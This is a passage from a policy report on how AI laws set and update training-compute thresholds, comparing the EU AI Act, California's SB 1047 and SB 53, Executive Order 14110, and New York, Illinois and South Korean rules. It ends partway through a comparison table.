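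They do describe two developments that would change this. Efficiency could start to improve faster than compute grows, in which case the threshold might have to be lowered, perhaps with a condition on development date to exclude older models. Or developers could stop training bigger base models and improve them instead through later training that uses little compute. Compute would then be a poor indicator of capability, and a much lower threshold would cover many more models without reliably identifying the advanced ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of this second development, though they noted that about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model went to later training.

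The comparison between the two growth rates matters less than has been suggested, because a threshold meant to find the leading 10 or 20 models should follow the compute used to train them, however quickly efficiency improves. Lowering the threshold would make sense if developers regularly matched those models with far less training compute, as Regnier thought DeepSeek had done.

### Who would review it, and how often

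Erben and colleagues consider three ways to keep the threshold up to date. A formula could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but developers would find it hard to plan, laboratories could influence the result by choosing what to disclose, and the formula would not account for efficiency. Reviews at fixed intervals would leave time to consult and examine evidence of risk, though companies might time their projects around them. A permanent expert body could respond fastest and would build up knowledge, but it would create more uncertainty for companies.

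The summary recommends that the enforcement authority conduct a review twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The review would consider the number of models covered, the capabilities of recent models and the evidence on efficiency. The implementation chapter leans towards the permanent body. The summary allows for combining the two by letting the AI Office call an extra review when something unexpected happens.

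Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in six months, and a regulator setting a threshold for six months would have to account for that doubling. Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, because a training run usually takes two to six months and developers should not discover halfway through that the rules have changed.

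The proposal has two main difficulties. The objection period for a delegated act lasts three to six months, so a threshold revised twice a year might take effect only shortly before the next revision began. A threshold that follows growth trends can also overshoot. If the Commission had adopted 10^26 in October 2025 and raised it at the suggested rate, the threshold would have reached between 5 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 by December 2026, level with or above the largest training run in Epoch's published figures. Regular review is the better part of the proposal because reviewers can notice an overshoot.

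### What a higher threshold would release

The main objection to raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that it would exempt models with the same capabilities that once justified the duties. GPT-4, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, was among the most advanced models in the world when lawmakers settled on 10^25. Erben and colleagues answer that older models are probably harmless, which is plausible after years of public use. But under their own framework, regulators would raise the threshold when evaluations consistently show little risk, and their argument for 10^26 relies mainly on the number of models.

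The objection is stronger for new models. Suppose a developer trains a model in December 2026 with just under 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency has improved threefold a year since August 2024. Training the same model with the methods of August 2024 would have taken about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 26 times Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest run on its list from before the Act entered into force. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the figure would still be 10 times that estimate. A higher threshold would therefore exempt some models more capable than any lawmakers had seen when they wrote the rules. Those models might still be well behind the leaders of 2026, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But that would not reassure people who are concerned about what a model can do rather than how it ranks.

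Rebuttal offers a way to exempt old models while keeping new ones covered. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects its capabilities. A provider should have a good case for an ageing model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a harder one for a new, efficient model at 9 × 10^25. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the provider of the new model would not have to make a case at all. Rebuttals create work for the AI Office, which the experts wanted to avoid, but an old model comes with years of test results and should be quick to assess.

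Erben and colleagues point out that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. The Commission would have some of the information it needs, since providers of general-purpose models must generally document their training compute and hand over the documentation on request. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk, and Out-Law describes DeepSeek's model as open source.

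Raising the threshold first would mean relying on designation, and the record so far gives little reason to do that. None of Epoch's 33 models is DeepSeek's. In spring 2025, Out-Law thought it "highly likely" that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek, but the Commission has not visibly used its designation power on DeepSeek or anyone else. In the year it meant to review the threshold, the Commission also put off work on the systemic-risk criteria in the February 2026 note, which seem to be the ones it uses for designation.

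Some critics would prefer to rely less on compute. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that compute may quickly become a poor indicator of risk, citing specialised smaller models and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. These examples are all ways to get more capability from less compute, so they do not support a higher threshold, even though the paper belongs to the same debate about competitiveness. The paper was written for a Brussels think tank, and the project was supported by Amazon and Microsoft, which are both members.

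Erben and colleagues mention that a lowered threshold could come with a development-date condition, so that the presumption applies only to models trained after a certain date. The same condition could also help if the threshold stays at 10^25. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, exempting everything released before 2026 would remove 45 of the 77 models expected by the end of that year. The remaining 32 would be about twice as many as the 15 near the frontier. It is doubtful that the Commission could do this by itself, since Article 51(3) contains no provision for exempting models by age.

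## How would California's SB 1047 have updated its threshold, and what does SB 53 do instead?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a state agency to reset the bill's compute threshold every year. But the agency could not change the bill's separate cost condition of $100 million, which left almost no room to lower the threshold in practice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used. Only the Legislature can change SB 53's threshold, with yearly advice from a state department.

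Early drafts of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so the threshold would have fallen as efficiency improved, without any new regulation. The bill's author removed that clause after four months.

### The yearly regulations

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer of a covered model would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

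The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a discount would have gained no advantage. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. Both dollar figures would have risen with consumer prices from 2026.

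From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body that includes the Department of Technology, would have set both compute figures. Under section 11547.6 of the Government Code, it had to issue regulations by that date and every year afterwards. They had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to cover models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm. The agency had to take into account:

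- the compute that developers had used to train covered models since identified as reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

SB 1047's final wording, "significant risk", supported lowering the threshold better than the EU's definition does, because the EU compares models with the most advanced ones. A model that poses a significant risk still does so after someone else builds a more dangerous one. The June 2024 draft had referred to models that pose the "greatest risk", which a regulator could have read as an instruction to keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the few most dangerous models.

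The criterion about past compute was limited to dangerous *covered* models, so it left out the best evidence for lowering a threshold, which is a dangerous model below it. The agency could still have considered such a model as a technological development. It might also have heard of one, because the bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk from a model outside the definition.

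Changing the threshold would have required the agreement of two bodies, because no regulation could take effect until a new Board of Frontier Models approved it. The Governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, and whoever appointed a member could remove them at any time.

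If the agency had adopted nothing by 1 January 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. The bill did not cover missed deadlines in later years, when the last adopted figures would presumably have continued. It also did not rule out a regulation that kept the figures the same. Still, anyone could have checked whether the agency had met its deadline, whereas the European Commission has to act only when it considers a change necessary.

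### Why the agency could hardly lower the threshold

The agency had no power over the $100 million. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the bill, states twice that the monetary thresholds were beyond its reach. Because a model had to pass both tests, the threshold that counted in practice was the larger of

T and $100 million ÷ p

where T is the agency's compute figure and p is the market price of one operation.

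Suppose cloud computing costs $1 million for every 10^24 operations. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations then costs $30 million. Even if the agency lowered the compute threshold T to 10^25 or 10^20 operations, the law still wouldn't cover the resulting model, however dangerous it was.

The agency's room to lower the threshold depended on the price of compute. Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. Heim and Koessler also estimated $70 million. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations at these and lower prices.

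| Market price of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effect of lowering the agency's figure to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 9.1 × 10^25 | Threshold falls by 9 per cent |
| $100 million | 10^26 | None |
| $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | None |
| $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | None |
| $10 million | 10^27 | None |

At the highest price, a tenfold cut in the agency's compute figure lowers the real threshold by 9 per cent, and at the other prices it has no effect. The agency could have raised the threshold much more easily, because any compute figure above the amount that $100 million buys would have taken effect in full. The only limit was its duty to keep covering models that posed a significant risk.

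The agency would have had a little more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs $21 million, so the agency could have roughly halved the threshold before the $10 million cost condition became the limit.

That was far less than the evidence seemed to call for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, compared the amounts of data used in fine-tuning and training. OpenAI said its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). According to leaked specifications, which the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee expected that evidence would show how little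 fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe, and wanted a regulator to be able to respond. Wiener's August amendments then added the $10 million condition, which *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents as permanent protection for people who build on open-source models.

Falling prices would also have raised the effective threshold without any decision by the agency. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024, the price halves over two years, and efficiency improves threefold a year. By 2026, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, each equivalent to nine operations in 2024. The law would then not cover a developer who spent that amount on a model that would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations to train with 2024 methods.

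The committee offered this limit to critics as reassurance. It wrote in its analysis that the cost threshold was "baked into the definition" and that only the Legislature could change it. It acknowledged that the Legislature might have to do so if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm. By the estimates of $70 million, the cost had already fallen below that level.

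This may not have mattered much at first, because the largest developers were going to spend well over $100 million anyway. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $350 million. Mowshowitz disliked the cost condition but conceded that by the time a developer trained a model with the compute that $100 million bought in 2026, someone else would already have trained a bigger one. A commenter on his post argued that the first hazardous model would probably be expensive. If so, governments would have time to respond before a similar model cost less than $100 million.

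That is a fair argument about where a danger will first appear, but it is weaker for the developers who follow. Once the capability is cheap to build, those later developers have no legal duty to test their models or protect them from theft. A lower threshold is supposed to cover them, but under SB 1047 only new legislation could have done so.

### The clause that would have lowered the threshold by itself

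The bill went through ten rounds of amendment between March and August 2024, according to the California Legislature's record. The changes that mattered for the threshold were these:

| Version | Models covered | How the threshold could change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Above 10^26 operations "in 2024", or with similar performance | Automatically, as efficiency improved |
| 16 April 2024 | Above 10^26 operations, or likely to match such a model of 2024 | Automatically, as efficiency improved |
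| Early June 2024 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | New legislation, apart from inflation |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | The same until 2027 | Yearly regulations by a new Frontier Model Division |
| Final text, August 2024 | The same until 2027 | Yearly regulations by the Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |

As introduced by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered models with similar expected performance on the usual benchmarks, and models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

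Read literally, the phrase "in 2024" limited the compute test to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of the March version, explained in a footnote that the phrase was a mistake and would be removed. In the April version, the California Legislature moved it to the performance test, which covered a model if its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

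The 2024 date would have lowered the threshold over time, because better training methods would let smaller runs match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match that model with 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 2025, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. Without the date, the comparison would have been with whatever developers could currently get from 10^26 operations, which a smaller run using the same methods would rarely match. Under the dated version, nobody would have had to estimate the rate of improvement for the whole industry, choose a new number or defend it in a consultation.

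The standard was hard to apply because the duties began before training. A developer had to predict how well its model would score and compare that prediction with a model nobody had built. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described 10^26 operations as roughly ten times the compute behind any existing model. A developer whose planned model was far above or below the standard could have answered with some confidence, but one near the line would have been guessing how both models would perform.

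It would also have reached small companies fairly soon. At $70 million for 10^26 operations, the run of 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2027 would cost $2.6 million even if hardware got no cheaper, and many start-ups can afford that.

The April version offered such companies a limited duty exemption. A developer qualified if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than an uncovered model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had the exemption. The new model's general capability also could not be greater than that of the comparison model. The developer then had to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake still complied with this part of the bill if it stopped operating the model and reported the error within 30 days of finishing training. As more models went through testing without incident,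 later developers would have found it easier to identify one for comparison. The exemption seems workable for methodical regulators and well-advised companies, though a start-up might have disliked signing anything under penalty of perjury.

On 20 May, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model, after some people raised good-faith concerns about burdens on smaller developers and academic researchers. He described these models as "today costing over $100 million", though the figure was not yet a legal threshold. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news article on a town hall meeting, reports that he promised amendments would stress the bill's focus on the "absolute largest models".

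In early June he replaced the performance clause with the cost condition. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislative tracking service MultiState, reports critics' concern that the clause could have covered smaller models with similar general capability over time. Supporters of regulation replied that limiting the bill to the largest and best-financed models would shorten its useful life. Mowshowitz blamed the change on industry lobbying and false claims about the bill, and pointed out that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger.

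Both descriptions of the clause are accurate. As the same capability came to need less compute, the clause would have covered smaller models, which is why its supporters wanted it. Wiener had promised that start-ups would face no new requirements, but he could not have kept that promise for long with the clause in the bill.

The Assembly committee added the power to issue regulations later that month. Its analysis gives reasons similar to Heim and Koessler's for moving the threshold in either direction: a 10^25 model might one day be capable of critical harm, or 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and testing them all could overwhelm the regulator. The same amendments removed the limited duty exemption, so if the cost condition had ever allowed a lower threshold, developers would no longer have had an easy way to exempt models with older capabilities.

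### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it applied only to the most expensive and largest models, which might give the public a "false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous. He wanted rules to take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

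Newsom was right that the final bill could miss dangerous small models, but this was largely the result of the June amendment, which Wiener had made to reassure the industry. The performance clause in the April version would have covered a small model that matched a large one in general ability. It would probably have missed a specialised model, such as one that was very good at designing proteins and poor at everything else, because it was based on *general* performance.

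Newsom did not mention the bill's yearly regulations, which were meant to address his point about keeping pace. The cost condition meant they addressed it only weakly for small models, so mentioning them might not have changed his conclusion. His other complaint was that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That supports looking at how people use AI, but it doesn't help a regulator decide before training starts which developers should take precautions.

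### What SB 53 changed

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. In its analysis *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Wiener's next bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. The committee calls SB 53's approach "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047's, and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

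Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The law sets no minimum training cost, but its heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, including reporting serious safety incidents.

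A lower compute threshold would therefore be far more effective under SB 53 than it could have been under SB 1047. If California lowered the SB 53 threshold to 10^25 operations, the $30 million run of 3 × 10^25 operations discussed earlier would produce a frontier model regardless of its cost. Under the revenue test, a company with $2 billion in revenue would have to meet the full set of duties for that model, while a start-up would have to meet the lighter ones.

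No agency can lower SB 53's threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill in September 2025. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions each year and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and none seem to be public yet.

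The department must consider stakeholders' views and the thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two of these criteria, but a performance clause like the one in the April draft would do badly on both, though outsiders could run the benchmarks once the model was available.

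SB 53's instructions to the department point towards raising the compute threshold over time. The department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of AI development, a standard that, like the EU's, moves as the most advanced models improve. SB 1047's final text instead called for covering models that pose a significant risk, whether or not they are at the frontier. In its findings for SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be needed. It did not ask the department to adjust the definition for such models.

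There is little pressure to raise the threshold yet, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 24 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. They expect more than three times as many by the end of 2028, and the department would then find it much harder to describe them all as frontier models.

### Advising instead of deciding

Under SB 1047, a new compute figure would have become law once the agency adopted it and the board approved. Under SB 53, a legislator must turn the department's recommendation into a bill. Both houses must then pass the bill and send it to the Governor, whose veto they can override with a two-thirds vote. Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the first such bill, if there is one, will go to his successor.

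A bill to change SB 53's threshold, if introduced in early 2027, would normally pass by mid-September and take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due. By then a threshold meant to track a fixed capability could already be three times too high. A two-thirds vote could bring the change into force immediately, but that much support is hard to get for a contested number. Consultation and the board would also have delayed the agency under SB 1047, but it would have had to finish within the year.

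The Legislature can change much more than an agency could. It could lower the compute figure for large companies only, exempt models trained before a certain date, or bring back a performance clause. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency could have changed two numbers, and lowering one of them would have had almost no effect. That power was mostly useless for a regulator worried about efficient models, and a good recommendation to a willing legislature would have been more useful.

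It is harder to say whether the Legislature would be willing to change the threshold. The history of SB 1047 is discouraging, since the one provision that would have lowered the threshold automatically was removed after a spring of objections from companies and researchers. An agency's decision would also have drawn objections, but SB 1047 would have required the agency to issue regulations and given it a list of matters to consider. Under SB 53, the Legislature has no duty to respond to the department's recommendations. If it ignores them, the 10^26 threshold stays in force, and the main consequence is that a public report will show the department's advice.

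## What do other laws, orders and bills say about updating?

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Secretary to keep its compute threshold of 10^26 operations up to date. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, before any change to the threshold had taken effect. New York and Illinois have since put the same threshold into state law, and only their legislatures can change it. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its government can change the number by decree, without a vote in the National Assembly.

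None of these texts requires anyone to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. They differ mainly in who could lower it and how hard that would be.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Secretary to make developers of certain powerful models report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws.

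Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define the "technical conditions" that determined which models were subject to reporting, and then to update them "as needed on a regular basis". "As needed" left the Secretary to judge whether a change was necessary, much as Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act does for the Commission. "On a regular basis" implied repeated reviews, but Biden set no interval. He also did not specify the grounds for a change, its direction or its maximum size. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not need their consent.

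Until the Secretary acted, three interim figures applied:

- 10^26 operations for training any model;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins;
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. It covered the kind of small, specialised model that Governor Newsom later said SB 1047 would miss, without covering every chatbot of the same size. A regulator worried about efficiency gains in one dangerous field could likewise set a lower threshold for that field and leave the general one unchanged.

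The cluster figure was useful because the government would have known who owned the machines for a 10^25 run, even though nobody had to report the run itself. A cluster that just met the figure could carry out 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed, or 10^25 in about 28 hours, though real training runs are slower.

The order gave a Secretary good reasons to lower the general figure. Its reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as substantially helping non-experts make biological weapons. Like SB 1047's "significant risk" test, this test does not depend on how a model compares with the most advanced ones.

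The definition also requires at least "tens of billions" of parameters, which limits how far down a lower threshold could usefully go. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 20 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^22

operations, about 2,000 times less than the interim threshold. The Secretary had far more room to lower the number than California's agency would have had under SB 1047's cost condition. The parameter test would have been more of an obstacle for distilled models, which are often smaller than this.

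Biden included a second adjustable threshold in section 4.2(c), which was to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The Secretary had to decide which models qualified and revise that decision "as necessary and appropriate". Until then, a model qualified only if it required more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 figure. Lowering only the 10^26 figure would still have left out efficient models trained on smaller clusters, but the Secretary could have changed both conditions.

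### The reporting rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to using the update power. It surveyed developers in January 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required quarterly reports. Companies would have had to include any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months.

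BIS wrote that it expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced, but it proposed keeping the threshold at 10^26. It put biological models in a separate survey, with their threshold still at 10^23. It did propose two changes to the definition of a cluster. Raising the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have excluded some clusters, while no longer requiring the machines to be in one data centre would have included others.

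BIS also specified how to count operations. Chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and BIS would have counted this as two operations, in line with industry practice. Counting it as one would have roughly halved each training run's total, with much the same effect as doubling the threshold. An agency that cannot change a threshold may still be able to affect what it covers through counting rules like this.

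There was little pressure to change the model threshold at that point. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, and that the lowest threshold in the order was above "all or virtually all models in use". If efficiency improved threefold a year, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 3.9 × 10^25 by September 2024, but hardly any developers were training at either level.

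BIS hinted that it expected the thresholds to rise. It predicted that more companies would cross them over the next few years, but added that the Secretary's updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities", which would require a higher threshold or some other narrower condition.

This comment appeared in the proposal's section on small businesses. American agencies must either certify that a rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses or publish an analysis of its effects. BIS certified the rule, partly because small firms, defined here as those with annual revenue of at most $47 million, could not afford to train above the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than such a firm's annual revenue, while a run of 10^25 costs only $7 million. BIS would therefore have found it harder to certify a rule with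 a threshold of 10^25, though it could still have adopted one after publishing the fuller analysis.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so the interim figures were never replaced. He could end the duty to update without the approval of Congress or a court because it came from an executive order.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) applies to frontier models, which it defines in almost the same words as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date still listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* when checked in November 2026.

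The New York State Senate (2026) text sets the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, and the same $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties.

The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. From 2028, the office must produce a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any". It can recommend a lower threshold, a higher one or no change. Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office has no list of criteria to consider and no instruction to review the compute threshold.

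The office has a general power to make regulations, but it almost certainly cannot use this to change the threshold. Section 1429 allows it to "implement the provisions" of the Act, including the definition that contains the 10^26 threshold. Legislators also allowed the office to add reporting and publication requirements, but they did not mention definitions.

Section 1425 makes it difficult for the office to use its reporting power to learn about efficient models below the threshold, because the Act applies only to frontier models. But the office could probably ask developers how much compute each frontier model took and how well it performs. After a few years, the answers would show how quickly the compute needed for a given performance was falling, at least above 10^26, and would be useful evidence for the yearly report.

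The earlier version of the Act differed in two ways that matter for efficiency. According to National Law Review, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing, and it also covered models made by distilling a larger one. The cost condition would have caused the same problem as in SB 1047. Legislators removed it, so a lower compute threshold would now take full effect.

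They also removed the clause on distillation, which dealt directly with one kind of efficiency. A developer can distil a frontier model to get similar abilities from a much smaller training run, and the clause would have covered the resulting model without anyone changing the compute threshold. Under the final text, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

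Another New York bill contains a stronger update clause, which covers rules for outside checkers. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the final amendments, introduced the bill in May (New York State Senate, 2026) to require independent checks on large developers. The office would have to review its rules for the checkers every year and update them as it thought necessary. Grounds for an update include changes in the scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. Gounardes could have applied the same wording to the compute threshold, but the bill does not change the threshold.

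### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as New York's law. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

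The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is the responsible agency, but it has no power over the threshold. From January 2029 it must report every year, in consultation with the Attorney General, and include any recommended updates to the Act. The wording is nearly the same as New York's, but the requirement starts a year later.

Two other Illinois bills contained provisions on updating that SB 315 lacks. *SB3312*, which had the same official title, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates, as in California. Another bill repeated SB 53's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day require new legislation. A legislator could still propose lowering SB 315's threshold, but could not cite an acknowledgement in the Act that this might become necessary.

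Under SB 315, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They are also "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with general-purpose models below the threshold, a useful provision that New York's law lacks. A serious incident with such a model would be better evidence for a lower threshold than any estimate of efficiency. But companies may not volunteer many of these reports, and the provision covers only developers that already have a frontier model, which excludes a start-up whose best model took 10^25 operations to train.

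### What a lower state threshold would change

In both states, a lower compute threshold would mostly affect large companies' smaller models. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish basic information about any model that crossed the threshold and report critical incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. Even if the legislature lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, a start-up that built a dangerous model with 10^25 would face no fine under either law for failing to report an incident.

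This makes a reduction less threatening to small firms, whose objections helped to remove the performance clause from SB 1047. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, so a lower threshold would affect their laboratories less. But a lower threshold would do little about small developers, who are among the most likely to benefit from efficient training. To deal with them, legislators would also have to change the revenue test or the penalties.

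Each state also has a practical reason to leave its threshold where it is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Developers benefit from having one definition to follow, and they would lose that benefit if one state lowered its threshold alone. But the common template could also make it easier to lower thresholds, because other states could easily copy a lower number that worked in California.

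### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if the total compute used to train it exceeds a certain level. The Act leaves it to the government to set that level by presidential decree, and the government chose 10^26 operations.

The government would change the number by amending the decree. The responsible ministry would draft the amendment and publish it for comment, normally for at least 40 days. The cabinet would then discuss it, and the President would issue it. The Assembly would not need to approve the amendment, but it could respond by changing the Act. This is probably quicker than the EU's procedure, which includes an objection period of three to six months.

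The government can raise or lower the threshold, but it must keep compute as the measure because the Act itself refers to it. Exceeding the threshold is apparently not enough, because a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. If so, lowering the threshold would have less effect than it seems, since an efficient copy of an older model might exceed it and still not count as the most advanced technology.

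### Bills in Congress and a model bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model federal law in April 2024. The law would have created a new agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern, from low to extremely high, based partly on training compute. The agency's administrator could have revised the tiers.

Tiers make lowering a threshold less drastic, because a regulator can move efficient models into a middle tier with lighter duties and wait for better evidence, instead of having to choose between all the duties and none. But developers of high-concern systems would have needed a permit, so the administrator's decisions about the tiers would also have determined who needed one. It is harder to get a legislature to approve that power than the power to decide who has to file reports.

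Two groups of senators introduced bills with a threshold of 10^26. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, so the office, which might have had some say over the threshold, was never created.

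Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The Energy Secretary could apparently propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. In the EU, by contrast, a change takes effect unless the legislature objects. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

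### The provisions compared

The table covers texts that a legislature passed or a government issued, including the EU and California provisions for comparison.

| Provision | Threshold | Who can change it | Grounds for a change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | State of the art, including better algorithms and hardware | In force, number unchanged |
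| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce Secretary | None given | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million | State agency with a board's approval, for the compute figure only | Significant risk of critical harm, technological developments | Vetoed in September 2024 |
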